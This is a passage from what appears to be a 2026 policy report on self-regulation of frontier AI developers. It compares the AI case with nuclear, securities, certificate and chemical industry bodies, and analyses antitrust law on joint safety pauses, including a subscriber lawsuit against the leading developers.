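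According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, some members challenged INPO in its first five years. Senior executives then reviewed the institute and gave it more power.

In the early 1980s a typical American plant produced 63 percent of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91 percent, and most had no automatic shutdowns. These are INPO's own figures. Federal regulation also became stricter after Three Mile Island, so INPO cannot take all the credit. Its members also had a commercial reason to follow its advice. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites an INPO vice-president as saying that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. An AI developer that delays a model for safety testing seldom recovers the cost so directly.

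The voluntary model is now under strain. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors was in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to another of the nine said it was too early to commit without knowing how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. Most of these newcomers have never run a plant, so they have not seen INPO's benefits first-hand. Insurers may push them to join as their reactors near operation.

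### FINRA and the stockbrokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) supervises more than 3,000 American brokerage firms and is the best-known delegated self-regulator. It gets its power from federal law, which first authorised bodies of this kind in 1938 and now requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join. A firm that resigns or is expelled usually has to give up that business.

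FINRA writes detailed rules for its members, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must approve most of them and can change any. FINRA's staff inspect firms and can demand their records. If they bring a case, a hearing officer and, normally, two people from the industry decide it. The losing side can appeal to a council within FINRA, and a firm that loses there can go to the SEC and then to a federal court.

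FINRA's fines are small by the standards of AI companies. Its largest, against the trading app Robinhood in 2021, was $57 million. A federal appeals court ruled in 2011 that FINRA cannot sue to collect its fines. Members pay mainly because FINRA can bar them from the industry if they don't.

In 2024 another appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The firm could have gone out of business before any public official looked at its case, and the court thought this probably gave a private body too much government power. An AI self-regulator that could shut a developer out of the market would probably face the same objection, so Congress would need to provide for very fast government review.

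### Browser makers and website certificates

When someone visits a secure website, the browser checks a digital certificate showing that the site belongs to that address. Companies known as certificate authorities issue these certificates, and a careless issuer could help a criminal impersonate a bank. Each browser maker therefore keeps a list of the issuers it trusts. Issuers and browser makers write common rules through the CA/Browser Forum.

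The CA/Browser Forum has no legal status, and its *Bylaws* state that it "has no regulatory or industry powers over its members or others". A new rule needs two-thirds of the certificate issuers' votes and a majority of the browser makers' votes, so either side can block it. In *A Year in CABF Ballots*, the issuer Sectigo describes a proposal that failed because no browser maker voted for it, although several issuers did.

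The browser makers can also act without the forum. In 2019 they supported a proposal to cut the maximum life of a certificate from 825 days to 398, but the issuers voted it down. Apple then announced that its browser would reject any new certificate with a longer life, and Google and Mozilla did the same. The issuers had to comply, since few websites will pay for a certificate that a major browser rejects. In 2025 Apple proposed a 47-day limit, to take effect by 2029, and no issuer voted against it.

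Browser makers have used the same power to punish individual issuers. In 2017 Google said that Symantec, then one of the largest issuers, had mishandled at least 30,000 certificates. Symantec called this an exaggeration and admitted to mishandling 127. Google's Chrome browser stopped trusting Symantec's old certificates in stages during 2018, which gave websites time to replace them. By then Symantec had sold its certificate business to a competitor.

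Browsers removed Entrust in a similar way. A ballot result from May 2024 lists it among 21 issuers that voted with Apple, Google and Mozilla on a routine matter (Zacharopoulos, 2024). Five weeks later Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates, because the company had repeatedly broken the rules and failed to improve as promised. Mozilla followed, and Entrust sold its public certificate business to Sectigo in 2025. The forum did not vote on either removal.

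This works partly because a browser maker loses little by enforcing the rules. Issuers are not its main customers, and websites can buy certificates from other issuers. Breaches are also easy to find, because Chrome has required issuers to record new certificates in public logs since 2018, and anyone can search these for errors. But the issuers have no independent tribunal to appeal to, and Google issues certificates itself, so it can remove a competitor from the market.

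### Responsible Care and the chemical industry

The American chemical industry set rules for itself without a regulator, insurer or gatekeeper to back them. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and public opinion turned against the whole industry. In 1989 its trade association made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Companies had to keep reducing their waste, for example, but each decided by how much. They also assessed their own progress each year. The association could expel members, but after a decade it had not expelled any for breaking the codes.

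In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether members improved faster than other chemical companies. They studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996, using federally required reports on toxic emissions. They weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous each is, then compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and type of production. By 1996, 160 of the companies belonged to the programme and owned about a third of the plants.

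Companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business were more likely to be members. Members also improved more slowly than non-members, but this result is less certain because it was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, partly because few companies joined or left during the period. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that the programme sped up members' progress, but it does not establish that the programme slowed them down.

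Over the same decade, the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by almost half. Only the comparison with non-members shows that this cut doesn't prove the programme worked, as the association could have claimed. King and Lenox suspect that some companies used their membership to hide poor performance, since it made good and bad performers look alike from outside.

Later research reached a similar conclusion about pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants up to 2001 and found that members' plants emitted about 16 percent more toxicity-weighted air pollution than comparable plants outside the programme. In a separate study, however, they found that membership reduced accidents.

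In response to criticism, the association replaced the codes with a new management system in 2002 and required outside verification of members' security measures (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005 it also required every member to obtain a certificate from an independent auditor. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* compares 821 plants before and after this change and finds no clear average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, finds no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

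These results are a warning for the White House accord, which relies heavily on outside auditors. A Responsible Care certificate, like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, covers a company's management system, not how much harm the company does.

### Where the power comes from

The five questions from the start show how differently these bodies work:

| Question | INPO | FINRA | CA/Browser Forum | Responsible Care before 2002 |
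|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | A board of members' chief executives; staff grade the plants | Its board, but the SEC must approve most rules | Issuers and browser makers, in separate votes | A board of chemical executives |
| Does a decision bind those who voted against it? | In practice, yes | Yes, by law | Yes, if the browser makers insist | Only on paper |
| Who monitors? | Staff and engineers from other companies | FINRA's staff, under the SEC's supervision | Auditors, browser makers and anyone who searches the logs | Each company monitors itself |
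| Who can punish? | INPO, the insurer and the NRC | FINRA, subject to appeal | Each browser maker | The association, by expulsion |
| How does a member leave? | By resigning, at the risk of losing its insurance | By giving up most of its business | By resigning, though browsers still apply the rules | By resigning, at little cost |

King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and gain nothing from protecting it. Similarly, King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful programmes discipline members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, assess compliance clearly and impartially, and have a forum for changing the rules.

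Four conditions seem to matter most: few members, a shared reputation, a gatekeeper that controls something the members need, and a regulator that can step in. A body can do without some of them. FINRA has thousands of members, but a statute makes up for that.

Few companies develop frontier AI, so they can easily monitor one another. But each is so important that an enforcement body would hesitate to suspend it, and the group is larger if it includes Chinese companies.

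AI developers only partly share a reputation. A disaster caused by one company's model could turn the public against all of them, as the Three Mile Island accident turned people against nuclear power. But AI developers compete for the same customers, so a smaller scandal at one may win business for the others. Nuclear operators had less to gain from each other's scandals because regulation limited competition between them. An industry with a shared reputation can also be tempted to spend on public relations, which may be cheaper than becoming safer.

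No independent gatekeeper controls access to AI computing power. The EU's AI Office can serve as a backstop regulator, but the United States does not license frontier models, so an American body would have no regulator comparable to the NRC to back it.

AI also changes faster than nuclear power, where inspectors visit fixed sites that use a small number of designs. When oil companies considered setting up their own version of INPO after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, Rex Tillerson, then head of ExxonMobil, pointed out that his industry kept moving into new places and using new technologies. A federal regulator warned that companies might not want competitors' inspectors to see confidential equipment. Both objections apply at least as strongly to AI, where a visiting engineer could learn how a rival trains its best model.

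### Licensed verification organisations

Several proposals would have governments license private organisations to check AI developers. In 2023 Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments set the results they want and require developers to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. In 2025 the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed a voluntary version, in which certified developers would gain protection from some lawsuits over other people's misuse of their models. A developer that lost its certification would lose that protection, so the size of the penalty would depend on how much those lawsuits might cost.

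Competition between verifiers could make them more efficient, but it could also reward the most lenient. Suppose each developer pays its verifier $20 million a year and will switch to another verifier if the developer fails an inspection. A verifier that wrongly passes a client keeps the $20 million unless the government finds out, in which case it loses its licence and all its clients. A verifier with four such clients earns more by being honest as long as the government catches more than one false report in four. With two clients, the government must catch more than half. A verifier with only one client loses the same $20 million whether it fails that client or is caught wrongly passing it, so even certain detection gives it no financial reason to be honest.

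There are only a handful of frontier developers, so several competing verifiers would have one or two clients each. The government could avoid this by licensing a single verifier for all the developers. It could also assign verifiers to developers and pay the verifiers from a common levy, so that no developer could dismiss a verifier for giving it a failing assessment.

### A supervised self-regulator for AI

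The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would write rules, as FINRA does, but unlike FINRA it would have no government oversight. A developer could refuse to join and carry on as before, and nobody outside the industry would have to approve the rules.

To turn a decentralised body into an AI version of FINRA, Congress would have to require frontier developers to join, have a public agency approve the rules, and give members a right of appeal. The agency would also need its own experts, because officials who cannot judge a rule on dangerous capabilities will tend to approve whatever the developers propose.

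A recent case suggests how much control the agency would need. In 2020 Congress created a private authority, supervised by the Federal Trade Commission, to regulate horse racing. An appeals court ruled the arrangement unconstitutional in 2022 because the commission could not change the authority's rules. Congress gave the commission that power within weeks, but courts have since disagreed about whether the authority may enforce the rules itself.

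FINRA's procedures would also be too slow for some AI risks, since an appeal can take years. An AI body would need the power to order a short pause at once, with the appeal heard during the pause.

### Compulsory pooled insurance

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) proposes an arrangement closer to the nuclear industry's. The government would require the leading developers to insure themselves against catastrophic harm, which ordinary policies usually exclude. A single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (one owned by its customers), would cover them all. The law would bar a developer from meeting the requirement through an insurer that it alone owns, because that insurer would have little reason to be strict.

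Insurance can make accidents more likely, because people take less care when someone else pays for the damage. Trout argues that an insurer's efforts to prevent losses are most likely to outweigh this effect when companies already take too little care, and finds several reasons to think that AI developers do. A developer cannot pay for damage that exceeds its assets, so it has little financial reason to worry about the excess. Companies are racing for customers, safety research also benefits rivals that did not pay for it, and founders of young companies tend to be overconfident.

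A mutual insurer gives competitors a reason to care about one another's safety. Suppose five developers share losses equally and one of them causes $10 billion of damage. The other four together pay $8 billion, so they would rather pay inspectors to prevent it. But the careless developer pays only $2 billion, which weakens its reason to be careful. The mutual would have to correct this by raising that developer's premium, making it bear more of the loss, or refusing to cover it until it fixes the problem. If the law forbids developers to operate without cover, refusing cover has almost the same effect as withdrawing a licence.

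The proposal has two main difficulties. Insurers set prices from past losses, and AI has not yet caused a catastrophe for them to learn from. The worst disasters could also cost far more than the mutual could pay. Its inspections might still be valuable, as INPO's have been, even if its prices were little better than guesses. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research.

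The insurance has to be compulsory because the developers would probably not set up the mutual on their own. The government would also have to check the insurer, since the developers that own it could agree to be lenient with one another.

### Cloud and chip suppliers as gatekeepers

Companies that supply computing power seem well placed to enforce rules for AI, as browser makers do for certificates. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes four roles that earlier researchers proposed for cloud providers: securing models against theft, keeping records of who uses large amounts of computing power, verifying what customers tell them, and cutting off customers that break the rules. Ansari found that 15 of 20 ways to monitor or control AI models in use could build on technology that commercial providers already run.

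These tools work best when the company running the model cooperates. Ansari found none that would be adequate against a well-resourced state running a model itself. The tools are also of little use against open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Once thousands of people have copied a model, nobody can recall it the way a browser maker can withdraw its trust from a certificate issuer.

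Suppliers' interests are a bigger obstacle to enforcement against frontier developers than against certificate issuers. A browser maker loses almost nothing when it stops trusting an issuer, whereas a cloud provider that cut off a leading developer could lose tens of billions of dollars. Google and Amazon also own part of Anthropic, and Google develops models that compete with Anthropic's. A provider might spare a developer it had invested in or cut off a rival on weak evidence. Google, Meta and SpaceX run many data centres of their own, so no outside cloud provider could stop most of their work.

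Nvidia has a wider reach because most leading developers use its chips, but it cannot take back chips it has already delivered. It could refuse to sell new ones, which would hurt a developer over months but would not stop a dangerous training run that week. Google designs its own chips, so it depends on Nvidia less than the others do.

Suppliers would make better gatekeepers if they carried out another body's decisions. An independent evaluator could rule that a developer had broken the agreement, and every supplier would then have to withhold new capacity from that developer on the same terms. No supplier could spare a favoured customer or gain by serving one that the others had refused. Contracts or legislation would have to impose this duty, and competition law would limit what suppliers could agree among themselves.

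### Whether developers should police themselves

The accord leaves AI companies to police themselves, which is what President Trump wants. His administration has generally treated regulation as a threat to America's lead over China. Supporters of this approach can point out that official rules take years to write, as the European standards did, while a company can change its own rules in a day.

The argument from expertise is the strongest, because governments struggle to hire people who understand the most advanced models. INPO avoids this problem by paying salaries comparable to the industry's and borrowing engineers from its members. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's inspections are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Self-policing can therefore be stricter than government inspection when an industry really wants it to be.

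Dave Karpf, who studies politics and technology, thinks AI developers should not have that chance. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) responds to Dario Amodei's plan for developers to admit outside evaluators and agree on limits to the pace of progress. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere, but argues that all the plan's proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they became inconvenient.

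Karpf's most practical objection is about the evaluators' pay. If they earn as much as Anthropic's engineers, the money will probably come from people who have invested heavily in Anthropic. If they earn a fifth as much, they will eventually apply for jobs there. Amodei compares the evaluators to officials who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks admit those officials only because the government requires it. He expects the evaluators to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

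The Enron case supports only part of Karpf's argument. The law already required Enron to have an independent audit, and the SEC already had the power to punish false accounts. Government backing was therefore not enough while the client chose and paid its auditor. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a public board to inspect auditors. INPO, which depends on engineers borrowed from the industry, is a counterexample to Karpf's worry about staff moving between an industry and its inspectors. However, these engineers inspect other companies' plants, and the NRC makes its own inspections.

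Voluntary oversight has also failed when a government relied on it too heavily. In 2004 the SEC set up a voluntary programme that left large investment banks to assess much of their own risk. The SEC's chairman ended the programme during the 2008 financial crisis and called it "fundamentally flawed".

A safety body should also stay out of politics. INPO does not lobby for nuclear power, because its members believe lobbying would damage its credibility. The policy executives on the Frontier Model Forum's board are well placed to argue for the industry in Washington, but their companies might need a separate organisation to judge whether a model is safe.

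Even good self-policing can weaken the regulator it depends on. Nieh has used the nuclear industry's strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer NRC inspections, while many new reactor companies are hesitating to join INPO. In AI, the government could take the companies' efforts as a reason not to create a regulator. An industry body could then still inspect and criticise its members, but a developer that ignored its findings could keep operating.

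## Keeping a safety agreement lawful under competition law

Competition law (antitrust law in the United States) limits what rival companies may agree to do. Its main purpose is to stop them from jointly raising prices or holding back products, but AI developers that agree to delay dangerous models are also holding back products. Members of a body strong enough to enforce such an agreement could therefore be sued for complying with it.

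### How a binding promise becomes evidence

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US statute, prohibits every "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints, and whoever sues must first prove that the companies made an agreement. Section 1 does not apply to a developer that delays a model on its own, because there is no agreement.

Companies that fix prices usually meet in secret and write little down, but a well-drafted safety agreement gives a plaintiff most of the proof. Its signatures show that the companies agreed, its trigger shows what they agreed to do, and the inspection records show that they did it. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, calls this the "real quagmire" because the features that make a pause work (commitment, notification, verification and consequences for defecting) also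 establish the terms of a possibly unlawful agreement.

An unlawful agreement is also hard to enforce, because American courts generally refuse to make a company do what the Sherman Act forbids. If a developer broke a joint pause and its rivals claimed its deposit, it could argue that the agreement to pause was illegal.

Private plaintiffs who win can recover three times their loss. Suppose four developers have 50 million subscribers in total, each paying $240 a year, and a court finds that a joint slowdown made the subscriptions worth 5 percent less. The loss is $600 million a year, which the court would triple to $1.8 billion. The plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one of the four developers. State attorneys general can also sue, and the Justice Department can prosecute the clearest breaches as crimes.

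This risk makes an agreement less stable. In the invented game between two developers, each earned 3 a year if both complied. If the expected cost of lawsuits lowers that to 2.5, the weight each must put on next year's profit to keep complying rises from 0.5 to about 0.63.

### Per se illegality and the rule of reason

American courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se and condemn them without hearing any justification. These include price fixing and output restrictions, in which competitors agree to limit how much they produce, develop or sell. A joint pause looks very much like an output restriction.

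An agreement can be illegal per se even if its purpose is to improve safety. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) gives the example of two developers that promise not to undercut each other so that both can afford safety research, which could still be price fixing. If one agreed to serve only businesses and the other only consumers, they would be dividing the market, which is also illegal per se.

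Courts sometimes make exceptions. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court judged limits on televised college football under the rule of reason because teams cannot stage a contest without agreeing on some rules, but it still struck the limits down. AI developers would find it harder to get rule-of-reason review, since they can build and sell models without agreeing on anything.

### Whether safety is a defence

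In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". In the Court's view, Congress had already settled that competition is good for the public, so it did not decide whether the engineers were right about safety. A developer that defended a pause by saying that competition makes AI too dangerous would be making much the same argument and could lose even under the rule of reason.

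Developers can reply that frontier AI is different in kind because the possible harm is catastrophic and most of the victims would never have bought anything from the developer. Felstead thinks a court might therefore look more favorably on a monitored pause triggered by a failed test. Such a pause is also much narrower than the engineers' rule, which covered both safe and unsafe projects. It stops work on models with a known danger and ends when the developer has dealt with that danger. This makes it similar to a product safety standard, which courts usually judge under the rule of reason.

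This is a good argument against per se treatment, but it is less likely to win the case. Badly built bridges can also kill third parties, and the Court still left it to Congress to decide when safety should override competition. Because a ruling would take years of litigation, a developer's lawyers may advise against an agreement even if they think it would probably be upheld.

### Which activities are riskiest

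Most cooperation on safety falls well outside the per se categories. Felstead thinks developers are unlikely to raise serious concerns by testing one another's models, sharing incident reports or building models together for safety research. The table ranks five common activities from lowest to highest legal risk.

| Activity | Antitrust risk | What would increase it |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information about attacks and jailbreaks | Low | Adding prices, customers or launch dates |
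| Testing one another's models | Low for public models, higher for unreleased ones | Learning when a rival's next model will be ready |
| Writing common safety standards | Moderate | Rules that shut out a competitor without a good technical reason |
| Hiring a shared auditor whose findings make everyone pause | High, but defensible | Tests that the members can influence |
| Agreeing directly to delay models | Very high | A fixed delay that applies whether or not a model is dangerous |

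In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, but only on models already released to the public. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) gives fear of antitrust scrutiny as one possible explanation for that limit. If so, the law has already made safety work less useful, because tests help most before a model is released.

The shared auditor comes from the coordinated pausing scheme, in which each developer signs a separate contract with the same evaluator. Separate contracts do not remove the legal risk, because courts have found conspiracies among companies that dealt only with a common partner, if each joined on the understanding that the others would. Felstead points out that one developer's failed test would still reduce another's output. The developers' best defence would be that the auditor is independent and has no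 discretion over the result. That defence conflicts with the advice to let an evaluator replace outdated tests, although a court would probably worry less about the auditor having discretion than about the developers having it.

### The request for a waiver

The legal question became urgent on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei published his plan for pacing frontier AI development. He wrote that it would help if the US government mediated the companies' talks "or at least" enabled them. He said the government need not take part but would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

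Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis publicly supported the plan the same day. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law before starting work. On 15 September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

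Altman's position is reasonable for much of the safety work. OpenAI can admit outside evaluators without any rival's agreement, and it can share most technical findings at little legal risk. But a common limit on the speed of development would require rivals to agree and would carry more legal risk, and his remark did not distinguish it from the other measures.

President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. He described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy" and asked why the industry's leaders wanted rules that could bankrupt them. He also announced an AI task force. Around the same time, Republican senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies from the antitrust laws.

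In the White House accord that followed on 29 September, the companies promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. The president's signature does not protect those meetings from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved their scheme to prop up petrol prices. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because officials could not grant immunity that Congress had not authorised.

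### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They hope to represent all paying US subscribers. They make a single claim, that the companies broke Section 1 by agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They want triple damages and an order ending the alleged agreement.

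The complaint relies on what executives said in public, as Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains. It contains no internal documents, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings. Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, sets out the main evidence:

- Amodei's essay called for "industry-wide coordination" and said that it would let companies slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage".
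- Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour.
- Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would take the plan's first step.
- Hassabis called the essay the right path and linked it to the industry standards body that he had proposed in July.
- Representatives of the companies had allegedly been meeting in a working group since July.

The subscribers treat the essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. They also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew of the legal risk, and that Altman's refusal to wait shows intent. The inference from the waiver request is weak, because a careful company may ask for permission simply because the law is unclear. If courts accepted that inference, lawyers would have to advise clients never to ask for one.

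Musk's three words do not commit SpaceXAI to do anything. The first step of the plan, which Altman accepted, is to admit outside evaluators, and that does not limit anyone's output. The working group could be much more damaging, depending on what its members discussed. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs must allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and similar behaviour by competitors is not enough on its own. If the subscribers pass that test, they can demand the companies' internal messages.

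The subscribers must also show that they lost something. Subscription prices did not rise, so they argue that they are paying the same price for models that improve more slowly than they would have under competition. They concede in the complaint that this effect has not yet appeared in any product, because development takes months. The complaint does not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake, and Huamani reports that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

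By 3 October the court had not certified a class and none of the companies had responded. OpenAI's response was due on 14 October, and the other three companies' responses were due the next day. The court set the first case conference for 23 December. The subscribers may also cite the delays that Anthropic and OpenAI announced within hours of each other on 30 November.

### When a standards body is liable

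A standards body can also break antitrust law, even if it is a nonprofit and sells none of the products it judges. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers wrote a safety code for boilers that most US states had adopted. In the early 1970s, a company called Hydrolevel began to win customers with a new device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive of the leading manufacturer of such devices, who was also vice-chairman of the society's boiler subcommittee, helped draft a question to the society about them. The subcommittee's chairman wrote a reply that made Hydrolevel's product seem unsafe, and the manufacturer's sales staff showed it to customers.

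In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), volunteers on a committee of the society, one of whom worked for a competitor of Hydrolevel, had used the society's name to suggest that Hydrolevel's product was unsafe. The Supreme Court held the society liable because the volunteers had appeared to speak for it, even though it had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it. An AI standards body whose testing committee included employees of one developer would run the same risk each time it declared a rival's model unsafe.

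*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned companies that manipulated such a body. A manufacturer proposed that a widely used electrical code allow plastic pipes for wiring. Makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code, paid for them to attend its annual meeting, and told them how to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The largest steel-pipe maker claimed the same legal protection as companies that lobby a government, since many governments turn the code into law. The Supreme Court rejected this claim because the association was a private body whose members included companies with an interest in restraining competition.

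In both cases someone with a commercial interest took over a procedure that was supposed to be technical. AI developers can protect a standards body from this by keeping members with a commercial stake out of decisions about particular products, publishing the reasons for those decisions, and letting an independent panel hear appeals.

### Lawful ways to cooperate

A developer runs the least risk under competition law when it acts alone, but then it binds only itself. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic warns in its share filing that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve recursive self-improvement, which makes it hard for the company to delay for long on its own. Unilateral promises can also turn into agreements. OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with, and start assisting, a careful rival that is close to building human-level AI. Felstead observes that OpenAI could stop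 competing on its own, but the rival would have to accept its help, and their arrangement might then restrict output.

A public announcement can also violate competition law. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, took action against Valassis, an advertising company, for using a call with investors to invite its only rival to end a price war. The FTC did not need to show that the rival had accepted, because it relied on a statute other than the Sherman Act. A developer therefore takes more legal risk by announcing that it will pause if its rivals do than by announcing an unconditional pause.

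Companies with a specific plan can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. In April 2020 the department took only days to clear a plan by medical suppliers to distribute protective equipment during the pandemic. But a favourable letter covers only the conduct the companies described, and the department can change its mind. Subscribers and state attorneys general can also still sue.

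The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives research ventures some protection. Courts must judge them under the rule of reason, and a venture that notifies the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing its agreement pays only actual damages if it loses an antitrust suit. In the example above, that would be $600 million a year instead of $1.8 billion. The act covers joint experiments and testing but excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or supply of a product, so it probably would not protect a pause.

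The same act protects standards bodies, but not the companies that take part in them. To qualify, a body must be open, balance the interests of those affected, decide by consensus and allow appeals. The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning might not qualify if those three companies write its rules and open-source developers have little say.

A separate 2015 law lets companies exchange information about cyberattacks and defences without breaking antitrust law. It could cover a warning about stolen model weights, but is less likely to cover evidence that a model can help someone make a pathogen. The law expires unless Congress extends it, as it has before, so companies need to check that it is still in force.

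Developers are best protected from antitrust suits when a law requires what they do. Felstead argues that if Congress ordered every frontier developer to stop at a stated danger level, stopping would plainly not be a conspiracy. Similarly, the rules of FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulator, are safer because a federal agency supervises them under a statute.

The Defense Production Act offers an option between an order and a private agreement. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored for national defence and the attorney general has approved. Officials must attend the meetings, so the companies would have less freedom than under the waiver Amodei wanted. Slowing AI development also might not count as national defence.

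| Route | What it protects | Could it cover a joint delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Acting alone | The developer's own decisions | No; it binds nobody else |
| Business review letter | The described plan, against the Justice Department for now | Possibly, but others could still sue |
| Research venture law | Joint research and testing, by limiting damages and ruling out per se treatment | Probably not |
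| Standards body law | The body, but not its members | Probably not |
| Defense Production Act | A sponsored and approved agreement | Perhaps, if it serves national defence |
| Legal requirement | Whatever the law orders | Yes |
| New exemption | Whatever Congress chooses | Only if Congress says so |

### Guidance or a new exemption

The Justice Department and the FTC had general guidelines on cooperation between competitors from 2000 until they withdrew them in December 2024. The guidelines described "safety zones", in which the agencies would not normally challenge a collaboration. One covered groups with no more than 20 percent of a market, and another covered research if at least three independent rivals were doing similar work. A group that included most of the leading AI developers would probably have fallen outside both zones.

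The two agencies have since opened a joint public inquiry into whether to issue new guidance. Felstead reports that several submissions asked them to protect cooperation on AI safety. He wants the agencies to say when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. Such a statement would reassure companies about how the agencies would act, but it would not bind the courts or stop a suit like the subscribers'.

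An exemption would do more to keep safety agreements lawful. The Law Reform Institute drafted a bill in 2025, modelled on the cybersecurity law, that would allow companies to exchange "information or assistance" to prevent or reduce the risks of frontier models. The Justice Department and the FTC could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. The bill would reduce the legal risk of sharing test results, but it does not clearly cover an agreement to delay a model. Felstead suggests Congress could also amend the research venture law to permit pauses that respond to a specific danger, last a limited time, and are open to review.

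In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an exemption from competition law "a ruse" and say the companies should instead structure their safety talks properly until Washington provides better leadership. There are good reasons for suspicion. The leading developers would gain from a slowdown that kept smaller competitors from catching up. An exemption for safety conversations would also be hard to police, because when a rival's next model will be ready matters to both safety and sales. Felstead, who wants some protection for safety work, also opposes a general exemption because the industry is already so concentrated.

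Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law allows companies to do more collective safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests.

New guidance from the agencies would probably be enough for the lower-risk activities in the ranking, but a binding agreement to slow down AI development needs either a legal requirement or an exemption with tight limits. An exemption could require the companies to name the danger, let an official observe their meetings, and end each pause after 90 days unless a public agency renews it.

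### The European position

EU law prohibits agreements that restrict competition and makes them automatically void. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover. An agreement can be exempt from the ban if its benefits outweigh the harm, consumers get a fair share of those benefits, the restrictions are necessary, and enough competition remains.

Companies have to judge for themselves whether they meet these conditions. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, notes that the EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004, so the Commission cannot grant an equivalent of Amodei's waiver. The only informal safe harbour it has since written for competitors' standards covers sustainability. The Commission can give informal guidance on a new question, but that guidance does not bind the courts.

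A 2021 case suggests how the Commission might view an agreement to slow AI development. It fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for restricting technical development, although they had not fixed any prices. They and Daimler had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers would be holding back a danger rather than a safeguard, but they would still have to show that only a joint delay could hold back that danger.

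### A checklist for a meeting of rivals on safety

Rival developers can still meet to discuss safety. These precautions reduce the risk, whatever the legal route:

- Write an agenda in advance, have an antitrust lawyer approve it, and keep to it.
- Send safety researchers and security staff, not people who set prices or schedule launches.
- Do not discuss prices, customers, release dates, training schedules or plans to buy computing power.
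- Give sensitive test results to an independent evaluator, who can pass on the danger without revealing the product plan.
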